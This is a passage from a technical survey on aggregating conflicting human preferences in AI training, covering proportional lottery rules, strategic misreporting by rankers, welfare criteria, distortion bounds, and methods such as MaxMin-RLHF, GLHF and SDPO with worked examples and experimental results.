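Kim and colleagues list another fault of maximal lotteries, that an answer can become less likely when rankers move it up. Suppose 5% of the rankers in the three-group example, all from A's group, first ranked the answers A, C, B. The minimax winner would then produce B 22% of the time. If those rankers moved B above C, giving the rankings in the example, B would fall to 20%.

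### Estimating each group's share

Random dictatorship would give proportional results, but it requires each ranker's first choice, which pooled pairwise votes don't always reveal. For example, a population split evenly between the rankings a > b > c and c > b > a produces the same 50–50 vote on every pair as one split evenly between b > a > c and c > a > b. Yet nobody in the first population ranks b first, while half the rankers in the second population do.

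Kim and colleagues instead calculate the largest share that could put each answer first. If 25% of rankers put C first, C gets at least 25% of the vote against every rival. Its worst result is therefore an upper limit on its first-choice share. Their algorithm has two steps:

1. For each answer y, find u(y), the lowest value of P(y, y′) against any rival y′.
2. Give y the probability u(y) divided by the sum of all the u values.

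In the three-group example, A's worst result is 40%, B's is 35% and C's is 25%. These add up to 100%, so the policy reproduces the groups' shares exactly. It also gives A 60% after the 60/40 vote. An answer that loses unanimously to some rival has a u of zero, so the policy never produces it.

When the u values add up to more than one, the result is only approximate. Each answer gets at least its first-choice share divided by that sum. In the population split between the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, all three u values are 0.5, so each answer gets a third, even b, which is nobody's favourite. Each half of the population gets its favourite a third of the time instead of half the time. With M answers, no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share. For three answers that limit is two thirds, which is what each group gets here.

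The approximation also makes the rule violate two axioms. Suppose the 60/40 dataset gains a near-copy of B, and rankers in both camps split evenly between B and the copy. The u values are then 0.6 for A and 0.4 each for B and the copy, so A's share falls from 60% to 43%. A developer could therefore weaken a majority by adding variations of the minority's answer.

The rule fails in a similar way when populations are merged. In one population, 50% of rankers order the answers *a*, *b*, *c*, 25% order them *b*, *c*, *a*, and 25% order them *c*, *a*, *b*. A second population is the same with *b* and *c* swapped. In each population, the rule assigns 50% to *a* and 25% to each of the other answers, but when the two are combined in equal numbers, it assigns only 45% to *a*.

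A developer can shift the rule towards the majority by multiplying each u by exp(s u), where a larger s makes the policy favour answers with high u more strongly. Setting s = 0 gives the original rule. As s grows, the policy settles on the answer whose worst pairwise result is best, which is always the Condorcet winner if there is one.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons from them in each of 50 runs. They measured how often each policy's choice beat a random film. They also calculated what fraction of its proportional share each group's favourite received, and used the lowest fraction as a second measure.

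| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest fraction of proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 77.8% | 0 |
| Minimax winner | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, s = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, largest s | 77.8% | 0 |

The u values averaged 0.189 over 20 films, so they added up to about 3.8. The guarantee was therefore only about 26% of a group's share, and the policy exceeded it. Proportionality lowered the win rate by nearly 18 percentage points. Win rate counts how many people prefer one film to another, which favors the majority, so a policy that serves small groups will tend to score lower.

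Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated rankers, the worst-served group got only 9% of its proportional share at s = 0 and almost nothing under DPO. On general instructions that allowed answers in different styles, it got 50% at s = 0 and 38% under DPO. When the answers were aimed at different levels of expertise, it got 14% and 13%, too close to show a clear advantage. In the style and expertise tests, GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the answers, which Kim and colleagues say added noise.

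Applying the rule to open-ended text also requires someone to decide which answers count as the same, since a thousand wordings of one opinion are clones of each other. The rule counts only first choices, so it gives no credit to a compromise that everyone ranks second, unless the compromise happens to do well in pairwise comparisons.

### Rankers who misreport

Rankers who know the rule may misreport their preferences to influence the result. Brandl and colleagues note that, by a 1977 theorem of Allan Gibbard, random dictatorships are the only rules that never reward misreporting and never choose an answer when there is another that everyone prefers. Every method that learns from pairwise votes is therefore open to some manipulation.

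In the hidden-context example, a 60% majority could gain by pretending to rank its main rival last. Kim and colleagues show that a minority can manipulate a reward model in the same way. Suppose 30% of rankers order three answers x, y, z, 45% order them y, x, z and 25% order them z, x, y. The Borda sums are 1.30 for x, 1.20 for y and 0.50 for z, so x wins. If the 45% group pretends to rank x last, the sums become 0.85, 1.20 and 0.95, and the group's favourite, y, wins.

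Randomisation offers some protection against misreporting, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), but maximal lotteries can still reward it. In the three-group example, the 35% group ranks the answers B, C, A. If its members report C, B, A instead, C beats both A and B by 60% to 40%, and the minimax winner always produces C. The group loses its 20% chance of getting B, its favourite, but also avoids a 50% chance of getting A, its least preferred answer. If its members value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, their average benefit rises from 0.35 to 0.50.

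The gains can be much larger when the groups are almost equal. In another example from Kim and colleagues, each of three groups has a different favourite answer and is evenly split between the other two. If the groups make up 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of the population, the first group's favourite beats both rivals and gets 100%. If the third group pretends that all its members prefer the second answer to the first, this creates a cycle and raises its own favourite from zero to 94%.

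Kim and colleagues' rule limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. A group with a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, and the limit is often lower. In the three-group example, no group can raise its favourite's probability above the group's own share. In the film experiment, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under the reward model, 1.2 under the minimax winner and 0.09 under the proportional rule with s = 1.

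The limit applies only to a group's favourite, so members can still gain by ranking their second choice first. If the 35% group reports C, B, A under this rule, B falls from 35% to 26%, but C rises from 25% to 44% and A falls from 40% to 30%. The group benefits if its members value C at more than about 47% of B's value, again counting A as zero.

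## Welfare and fairness criteria for judging the result

A *welfare criterion* is a standard for judging the policy that a voting rule or training method produces, based on how well each ranker does under that policy. The axioms in the previous section apply to the voting rule itself. Most welfare criteria require a number for how well each ranker does, called the ranker's *utility*, which comparisons don't directly provide. Others require only each ranker's ordering of the outputs.

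### The criteria and what they compare

Let uᵢ be ranker i's average utility over the outputs of a policy π, and let n be the number of rankers. Let Tᵢ(k) be the probability that π produces one of ranker i's top k outputs.

| Criterion | Formula | What it compares between rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximise (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n | Sizes of gains and losses |
| Maximin | Maximise the lowest uᵢ | Levels of utility |
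| Leximin | Maximise the lowest uᵢ, then the second lowest, and so on | Levels of utility |
| Nash | Maximise (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ) | Nothing, but each ranker needs a zero point dᵢ |
| Generalised Gini | Maximise w₁u₍₁₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with utilities sorted from lowest to highest and w₁ > … > wₙ > 0 | Both levels and sizes |
| Pairwise win rate | P(π, π′) above one half | Nothing about utility, but every vote counts equally |
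| Pareto improvement | No uᵢ lower under π than under π′, and at least one higher | Nothing |
| Stochastic dominance for every ranker | Tᵢ(k) at least as high under π as under π′, for every i and k | Nothing |

In the utilitarian average, one ranker's gain can offset another's loss, so a unit of utility has to mean the same for both. Adding a constant to one ranker's utilities does not change the order of the policies, because it shifts every policy's score equally.

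Maximin requires only identifying who is worst off, but it ignores everyone else. It treats utilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 as equally good as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the second set, and *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends it over maximin.

The Nash product multiplies together the rankers' gains over their zero points, where a ranker's zero point is usually the worst outcome the ranker would accept. Multiplying one ranker's utilities and zero point by ten multiplies every policy's score by ten, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

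The generalised Gini function gives the largest weight to the worst-off ranker. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 score 0.37. Moving 0.1 from the best-off ranker to the worst-off raises the score to 0.41, although the average stays at 0.5. The *Pigou–Dalton principle* requires that such a transfer count as an improvement. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the function turns into maximin as the first weight approaches one and the others approach zero.

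The utilitarian, Nash and maximin criteria also belong to a single family, the *p-means*:

W(p) = ( (u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the utilitarian average. As p approaches zero, W approaches the geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same order as the Nash product if every zero point is zero. As p approaches minus infinity, W approaches the lowest utility. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the Pigou–Dalton principle holds for every p below 1.

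### Scoring the three groups

In the previous section's example, 40% of rankers order the answers A, B, C, 35% order them B, C, A, and 25% order them C, A, B. Suppose a first choice is worth 1 to everyone, a second choice 0.5 and a third choice 0.

The Nash column gives the geometric mean over the whole population, with each zero point set to 0. The Gini column treats the three groups as equal parties and uses the weights above.

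| Policy | Shares of A, B, C | Utility of the 40%, 35% and 25% groups | Average | Worst-off group | Nash | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0, 100, 0% | 0.50, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.29 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 33, 65, 2% | 0.65, 0.66, 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.480 | 0.39 |
| Nash optimum | 38, 43, 18% | 0.60, 0.53, 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.509 | 0.45 |
| Proportional shares | 40, 35, 25% | 0.58, 0.48, 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.506 | 0.48 |
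| Minimax winner | 50, 20, 30% | 0.60, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.486 | 0.44 |
| Equal chances | 33, 33, 33% | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The utilitarian criterion selects a policy that always answers B, which leaves the smallest group with nothing. An unpenalised reward model also selects B. Maximin, leximin and the Gini function select a mixture that gives each answer an equal chance. The Nash criterion selects a mixture in which each group's utility is proportional to its size. IPO at β = 0.1 produces nearly the same mixture as the Nash criterion, but this is a coincidence, because IPO's mixture changes with β.

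The minimax winner isn't the best in any of the four score columns. Proportional shares have a higher average and a better worst case, and equal chances have the same average with a much better worst case. The minimax winner's guarantee covers only win rates, not utilities.

The result also depends on whether each person or each group counts once. Each answer is worth 1 to one group, 0.5 to another and 0 to the third, so the three groups' utilities add up to 1.5 under every policy. If each group counted once, regardless of its size, all policies would tie under the utilitarian criterion, so B leads only because the groups differ in size.

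Which policy has the higher average also depends on the value of a second choice. If that value is s instead of 0.5, always producing A averages 0.40 + 0.25s and always producing B averages 0.35 + 0.40s, so A is better when s is below one third. The rankings alone don't determine s, and the minimax winner doesn't depend on it.

### Changing one group's scale

Suppose the 40% group reports utilities of 2, 1 and 0 instead of 1, 0.5 and 0. Its members still rank the options in the same order, and the relative sizes of their gains are unchanged. But the utilitarian average of A rises from 0.525 to 0.925 and that of B from 0.55 to 0.75, so A replaces B as the utilitarian choice. Stretching the group's scale by anything over 12.5% switches the result.

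The same exaggeration hurts the group under maximin. Its members now appear better off than the others, so the best policy for the worst-off group produces A only 13% of the time, down from 33%. The exaggeration doesn't change the Nash choice.

The Nash criterion is instead sensitive to the zero point. If the 35% group adds 1 to each of its utilities and the zero point stays at zero, its members already appear well off. The Nash choice then produces A 97% of the time and C 3%, and B, that group's favourite, drops from 43% to 0%. Subtracting each group's lowest possible utility restores the original result, because the added constant cancels.

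### A win rate above one half is not dominance

Suppose a ranker orders three outputs from best to worst. One policy produces the best output 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time. Another always produces the middle output. The ranker prefers the first policy's output in 60% of comparisons between the two. But if the ranker's utilities for the three outputs are 1, 0.9 and 0, the first policy's average utility is 0.6 and the second's is 0.9. If the best and worst outputs stay at 1 and 0, the first policy is better for this ranker only when the middle output's utility is below 0.6.

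Stochastic dominance rules out such reversals. For three outputs with utilities v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃, a policy's average utility can be written as

(v₁ − v₂) T(1) + (v₂ − v₃) T(2) + v₃

Neither difference is negative, so if one policy's T(1) and T(2) are both at least as high as another's, its average utility is also at least as high for every set of utilities that fits the ranker's order. In this example, the random policy has T(1) = 60% and T(2) = 60%, while the policy that always gives the middle output has T(1) = 0% and T(2) = 100%. Neither policy dominates the other, so which one is better depends on utilities that can't be determined from the order.

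Dominance can't resolve the conflict among the three groups, because their utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 always total 1.5, so any change that helps one group hurts another. No policy is a Pareto improvement on any other, and none dominates another for all rankers. The objective of SDPO, the algorithm that trains for dominance, would therefore not favor any of these policies over another.

### Fair on average or fair every time

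In the three-group example, choosing each answer with equal probability gives every group an average score of 0.5, but each answer is some group's last choice. If a developer applies maximin to each answer and then averages the results, every policy therefore scores zero.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these two calculations the welfare of expected returns and expected welfare. It argues that only the welfare of expected returns guarantees fair treatment, because a welfare function such as generalised Gini isn't linear. This is reasonable when a user asks many questions or a robot serves the same people every day, since good and bad outcomes can balance out. It is less convincing for a single important decision, because the losing group has no later chance to do better.

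### Multi-party training with welfare functions

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, train one policy for several parties whose comparisons arrive separately labelled. For the Nash criterion, their method has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward for each party. The rewards are weighted sums of known features, and the parties share a smaller set of underlying factors, so data from one party help to estimate the rewards of others.
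2. Work out which other reward weights are also consistent with each party's data.
3. Score each policy by its Nash product under the least favourable of those weights, using each party's worst possible answer as its zero point.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in the third step discourages answers that the data barely cover. Replacing the product with a sum gives the utilitarian version, and replacing it with a minimum gives the leximin version, though strictly speaking the minimum is maximin because it doesn't break ties.

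To show why separate rewards help, Zhong and colleagues use the evenly divided population from earlier, in which half the rankers order the answers a, b, c and half order them c, b, a. If everyone values a second choice at 0.9, always producing b gives an average utility of 0.9, while choosing among the three at random gives 0.63. If everyone votes exactly according to their ranking, the pooled votes don't show that b is the better compromise. But if people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, as the method assumes, about 59% of pooled votes favour b over a, because each half is nearly indifferent between its top two answers and often picks b. The noisy votes therefore contain some information about the strength of preferences.

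The paper's results are theorems, and it includes no experiments. For the Nash version with M parties, r shared factors and n comparisons per party, the main term of the error bound is proportional to M r/√n. Doubling the number of parties therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each party to keep that term constant. Unlike the utilitarian version, the Nash and leximin versions also need data on each party's worst answers to estimate the zero points.

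The choice between these criteria may matter less in practice than in the worked example. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment by Bakker and colleagues (2022) in which policies trained for different welfare functions received similar average ratings and did about equally well for the most dissenting participants. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the particular data and object that the experiment ignored zero points.

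### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) applies maximin to language models without labels for which group each ranker belongs to. It learns several reward models by expectation-maximisation, much as EM-DPO learns several policies, but it assigns each ranker entirely to one group. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and uses PPO to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

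In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The two goals are compatible, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when serving one group necessarily harms another.

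The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and GPT-4 simulated two groups of rankers with opposing preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times the size of the other, the model's accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

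Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained policies with the original model on 50 prompts. The table shows the two groups' win rates in three datasets, with the majority group first where the groups differ in size.

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
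| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from equal numbers of rankers in each group, so the second row is the fairest comparison. MaxMin-RLHF did better in all six cases, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. But with 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the evidence for an advantage over balanced data is weak. The minority's win rate fell sharply under the ten-to-one mix, and that result is more consistent.

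### Fairness-induced preference-based reinforcement learning

*Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2023) uses the generalised Gini function for control tasks. Its method, FPbRL, learns a separate reward for each objective, and an objective can stand for one user. FPbRL predicts which of two clips a ranker prefers by adding up each objective's discounted rewards for each clip, combining the totals with the Gini function and putting the two results into the Bradley–Terry formula. PPO then maximises the Gini function of the policy's expected returns, which gives the worst-off objective a weight of 1, the next worst-off 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on.

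FPbRL had a higher welfare score than both PPO and ordinary preference-based training on three simulated problems, and it spread the benefits most evenly on each. The problems were balancing the populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resources on a grid, and controlling traffic from four directions at a junction. At the junction, the more even spread slightly increased the total waiting time because the controller gave more priority to roads with fewer cars.

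A program supplied the comparisons in these tests. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the journal version of the work, Siddique and colleagues also simulated short-sighted and erratic rankers and report that FPbRL still balanced efficiency and fairness. However, the method models a ranker who already judges each clip by its overall fairness. Learning from such a ranker is a different problem from combining the rankings of people who each care only about their own objective.

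*LEMUR* comes closer to the problem of disagreeing rankers, since its simulated teachers have different utilities. On a two-legged running task, its best compromise policy reached a Gini welfare of 4,886, compared with 3,313 for an earlier method. The standard deviations over five runs were 412 and 929.

### The cost of learning rewards first

All of these methods learn rewards before they apply a welfare function, so they again need the extra networks or parameters and the assumption that preferences fit a reward. For parties whose preferences fit no reward, Zhong and colleagues replace the welfare functions with the minimax winner of the averaged preferences.

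Most welfare functions need utilities that can be compared across groups, and pairwise rankings don't provide them. Adding 5 to all of one group's Bradley–Terry rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but a maximin algorithm may then never treat that group as the worst off. Subtracting each group's minimum reward, as Zhong and colleagues do, removes this arbitrary constant. MaxMin-RLHF's published objective doesn't include this correction.

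The scale of the rewards is also ambiguous. If 90% of one group prefer x to y and 60% of another prefer y to x, the Bradley–Terry reward gaps are 2.20 and 0.41. A utilitarian sum treats the first group as having more than five times as much at stake, although its members may simply agree more or answer more consistently. The Nash product avoids comparing these scales if the zero points are right.

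Reward models can also predict some rankers' choices more accurately than others'. Gowaikar and colleagues measure this with the largest error for any ranker and with inequality measures from economics, such as the Gini coefficient. If a model is wrong 10% of the time for one ranker and 30% for another, the Gini coefficient of its errors is 0.25. If the error rates are equal, the coefficient is zero, even if the model is wrong half the time for everyone. These measures assess the fairness of the predictions but not of the policy, which can ignore a minority even when the model predicts that minority's choices perfectly.

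### Distortion

Rankings alone can't always identify the best policy, even for one ranker. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two policies and two prompts. Each policy gives the better answer to a different prompt, so the right choice depends on which prompt matters more. Comparing answers to the same prompt can't determine that.

*Distortion* measures how much average utility a method can lose because it uses only comparisons. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may provide only half the best achievable average utility.

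Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse it for methods that learn from human comparisons. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each ranker prefers x to y with probability σ(t(u(x) − u(y))). The number t, the same for everyone, sets how reliably rankers choose what is better for them. If each ranker makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

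D = (t/2) × (1 + exp(−t)) / (1 − exp(−t))

The minimax winner achieves this bound given unlimited comparisons. A reward model without a penalty has a distortion of at most D², and at least about t when t is large.

| t | Chance of choosing an answer that is better by 1 | Lowest possible guarantee D | Upper bound for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
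| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the worst case worse, because the noise in people's choices is what reveals how strong their preferences are.

A population with t = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19.9% of rankers value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. Members of the minority choose a 99.3% of the time, and the others choose it 37.8% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly, so pooled votes can't distinguish a from any other answer. Yet a has an average utility of 0.199, almost 2.5 times the 0.080 of each other answer. Each member of the minority has ten times as much at stake as each of the other rankers, but their probability of choosing a is only about four times as far from 50%.

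The proof for the minimax winner uses the shape of the logistic curve. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals L = 1/4, and the average slope between 0 and t is ℓ = (σ(t) − ½)/t. Gölz and colleagues use these slopes to show that, for average utilities U,

P(x, y) − ½ ≤ t ( L U(x) − ℓ U(y) )

The same inequality holds for random policies. If x is the minimax winner and y is the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero, so U(y)/U(x) can't exceed L/ℓ, which equals D.

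This bound still holds when the policy must stay close to a reference policy, provided that the opponent faces the same limit. Under this limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with t, and it can become unbounded if certain pairs appear in the data more often than others. In one of Gölz and colleagues' constructions, most comparisons involve an answer c that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but puts a and b in the wrong order. The policy can't move far enough from the reference policy to produce c often, so it picks the worse of a and b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

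These bounds describe worst cases, and a method with a worse bound can still do better on a given population. In the three-group example with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the reward model picks B, the policy with the highest average utility, while the minimax winner's average is lower by a factor of 1.1. Distortion measures only average utility, so a method with low distortion can still serve a minority badly.

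*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group in a chosen list, including groups that overlap. Its algorithm, GLHF, uses one comparison from each person and a record of which groups that person belongs to. It measures each group against the best single policy for that group, and its distortion bound approaches D for all the groups at once. The number of people needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so halving that group's size roughly doubles the number needed.

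One test of GLHF used human ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback. GLHF does better partly because it can give different groups different answers, which a single shared policy can't do. Groups whose members agree benefit most, and a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to produce. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a distortion below D.

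## Improving a policy for every ranker at once

GLHF limits how far each group's average utility can fall below what that group's best policy would give. SDPO, from Farajzadeh and colleagues, has the more modest aim of changing an existing policy only in ways that leave no ranker worse off. It needs each ranker's ordering of the outputs but no utilities. The tradeoff is that it can move probability only between outputs that every ranker puts in the same order.

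### Dominance covers every reward that fits the ranking

Farajzadeh and colleagues say that a new policy dominates the starting policy for a ranker if its average reward is at least as high under every reward function that fits the ranker's order. There are infinitely many such functions, but it is enough to compare the two policies' values of T(k), the probability that a policy produces one of the ranker's top k outputs, for every k.

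The earlier formula for three outputs extends to N outputs with rewards v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_N. A policy's average reward is

(v₁ − v₂) T(1) + (v₂ − v₃) T(2) + … + (v_{N−1} − v_N) T(N−1) + v_N

As before, none of the differences is negative, so the average reward can't fall unless some T(k) does.

The converse also holds. A reward of 1 for the ranker's top k outputs and 0 for the rest fits the ranker's order, apart from ties that tiny adjustments can break. The average of this reward equals T(k), so if T(k) fell for some k, the average reward fell too. Requiring that T(k) not fall for any k is therefore no stricter than the definition.

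Economists use the same test to compare lotteries, and *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) contrasts it with comparing lotteries by win rate. With four or more outputs, win rates can form a cycle even for a single ranker with a consistent order. Suppose a ranker orders four outputs w, x, y, z from best to worst. Policy p always produces x, policy q produces w 60% of the time and z 40%, and policy r produces w 40% of the time and y 60%. Then q beats p by 60% to 40%, r beats q by 40% to 36% with the rest ties, and p beats r by 60% to 40%. A developer who kept replacing the policy with one that beat it could end up back at the first policy. Dominance can't cycle this way, because each update can only raise a ranker's T(k) or leave it unchanged.

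Since no ranker's average reward falls, no welfare function that increases with the rankers' utilities can fall either. The utilitarian average, maximin and the generalised Gini function are all of this kind, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them to know that the change is acceptable. But the new policy is only guaranteed to be at least as good as the starting one, and the best policy under any of these criteria may be quite different.

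### Moving probability along unanimous pairs

A *unanimous pair* is two outputs that every ranker orders the same way. If everyone prefers x to y, moving probability from y to x preserves dominance for everyone. Suppose a ranker puts x in position 2 and y in position 5, and we move 0.1 of probability from y to x. T(2), T(3) and T(4) each rise by 0.1. T(1) doesn't change because neither output is the ranker's favourite, and T(5) and later totals don't change because they include both outputs. The positions differ between rankers, but x always comes before y, so no T(k) falls for anyone.

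SDPO turns this into a training method:

1. Sample a set of outputs from the starting policy and have every ranker order them.
2. Visit the rankers in random order. At each turn, move probability to that ranker's best-ranked output from the outputs that all rankers place below it.
3. Use the resulting probabilities as a target, and train the policy to raise the log-probability of each output in proportion to its target probability.

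The third step uses a policy gradient method like REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to how well it turned out.

Suppose there are four outputs, a, b, c and d, each with a probability of 25%. One ranker orders them a, b, c, d and the other b, a, d, c. They disagree on the order of a and b and on the order of c and d, but both prefer a and b to c and d, so they agree on four of the six pairs.

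| Policy | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| First ranker goes first | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Second ranker goes first | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the two orders | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

When the first ranker goes first, all the probability on c and d moves to a. On the second ranker's turn, no probability can move to b, because a is the only other output with any probability and the first ranker prefers a to b. The second ranker still gains, because the chance of getting one of its top two outputs rises from 50% to 100%, while the chance of b stays at 25%.

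All three new policies dominate the starting one for both rankers, but none of the three dominates another for both. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why dominance hasn't served as a general criterion for the best policy, since it orders only some pairs of policies. In SDPO, the random order of the rankers determines the choice where dominance doesn't. With a new random order for every set of samples, the policy that best fits the targets is the average of those targets, which here is half a and half b.

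This is similar to *random serial dictatorship*, which picks a random order of people and lets each in turn narrow the options to their favourites among those that remain (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*). Under that rule, a person with a single favourite who goes first decides everything, whereas the first ranker in SDPO can take only what all the others would give up.

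### How much agreement the method needs

Suppose a third ranker joins the example and orders the outputs c, a, b, d. All three rankers now agree only that a and b are each better than d. The target still removes d, but c keeps its 25%, even though two of the three rankers put it third or last. Its share can't grow either, because the second ranker prefers d to c.

Farajzadeh and colleagues illustrate the effect with two rankers and eight outputs, which make 28 pairs. The rankers agree on 17 pairs in the example of moderate agreement and on three in the example of low agreement.

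Where the unanimous pairs fall in the rankings matters more than how many there are. In the moderate example, each ranker's favourite is the other's sixth choice, so only two outputs rank below either favourite for both rankers. If all outputs start with equal shares and step 2 moves probability only to favourites, it moves 25% of the total. But both rankers have the same second choice and prefer it to five other outputs, so moving probability along those pairs could put 75% on this compromise. In the low-agreement example, each favourite is the other ranker's last choice, so no probability could move to either favourite, although the three unanimous pairs would allow 37.5% to move to other outputs. The authors' diagram shows shifts in this case, which suggests that the algorithm also moves probability to outputs further down each ranking.

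More rankers make unanimity much rarer. If n rankers order the outputs at random, they all agree on any given pair with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Among 28 pairs, the expected number of unanimous pairs is 14 for two rankers, 1.75 for five and about 0.05 for ten. Sampling more outputs helps a little, since doubling their number roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which makes up for two extra rankers.

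Real rankers agree more than this, but they also make mistakes, and a single mistake can stop a pair from being unanimous. Suppose everyone shared the same preferences and made independent errors about 11% of the time, the rate that would explain the agreement in *TaP*. Ten rankers would then all choose the better output on about 31% of pairs, and 100 rankers would do so on about one pair in 115,000. SDPO would hardly change the policy, even though the rankers' preferences were identical. Repeating questions or smoothing the rankings could remove errors before the algorithm looks for unanimous pairs, but smoothing might also remove the minority views that SDPO is supposed to protect.

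SDPO also needs every ranker to order every sampled output, and most language-model datasets have too few labels per pair to show that all the rankers agree.

Unanimous pairs don't capture every change that would benefit everyone. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four people in which no option is worse than another for all of them, yet everyone prefers an even chance of a or b to equal chances of a, b, c and d. Their example includes ties, but it also works without them if the rankings are

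- a, c, b, d
- b, d, a, c
- a, d, b, c
- b, c, a, d

No pair is unanimous here, so SDPO cannot make a move. But moving all of c's probability to a and all of d's to b raises every ranker's T(1) from 25% to 50%, leaves T(2) at 50% and raises T(3) from 75% to 100%. The move from c to a alone would hurt the last ranker, who prefers c, but the move from d to b makes up for it. A linear program could find such combinations, because every T(k) is a sum of probabilities and dominance only requires that none of these sums fall. With four rankers and four outputs, this takes only 12 constraints.

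### The Point Bot experiment

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that pushes itself across a flat surface from a start to a goal. The environment comes from *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), where the robot is subject to drag and random disturbances, and grey regions carry an uncertain penalty. The two simulated rankers preferred shorter paths, but one didn't care about the grey regions and the other wanted to avoid them.

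The researchers compared three ways of improving a starting policy that imitated demonstrations reflecting both preferences. The reward-model baseline (RM) was idealised because it trained on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, with a bonus for varied behaviour. SPO trained on pairwise rankings using soft actor-critic, with a replay buffer of 1,000. SDPO used only the rankings.

The table gives the gains in average reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of that policy's reward. The "combined" row gives the same measure for an equal mixture of the two rewards.

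| Measure | RM | SPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, ranker 1 | 0.843 | 1.800 | 0.620 |
| Gain, ranker 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | 0.438 |
| Gain, combined | 0.549 | 1.772 | 1.090 |
| Dominance, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dominance, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Win rate, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

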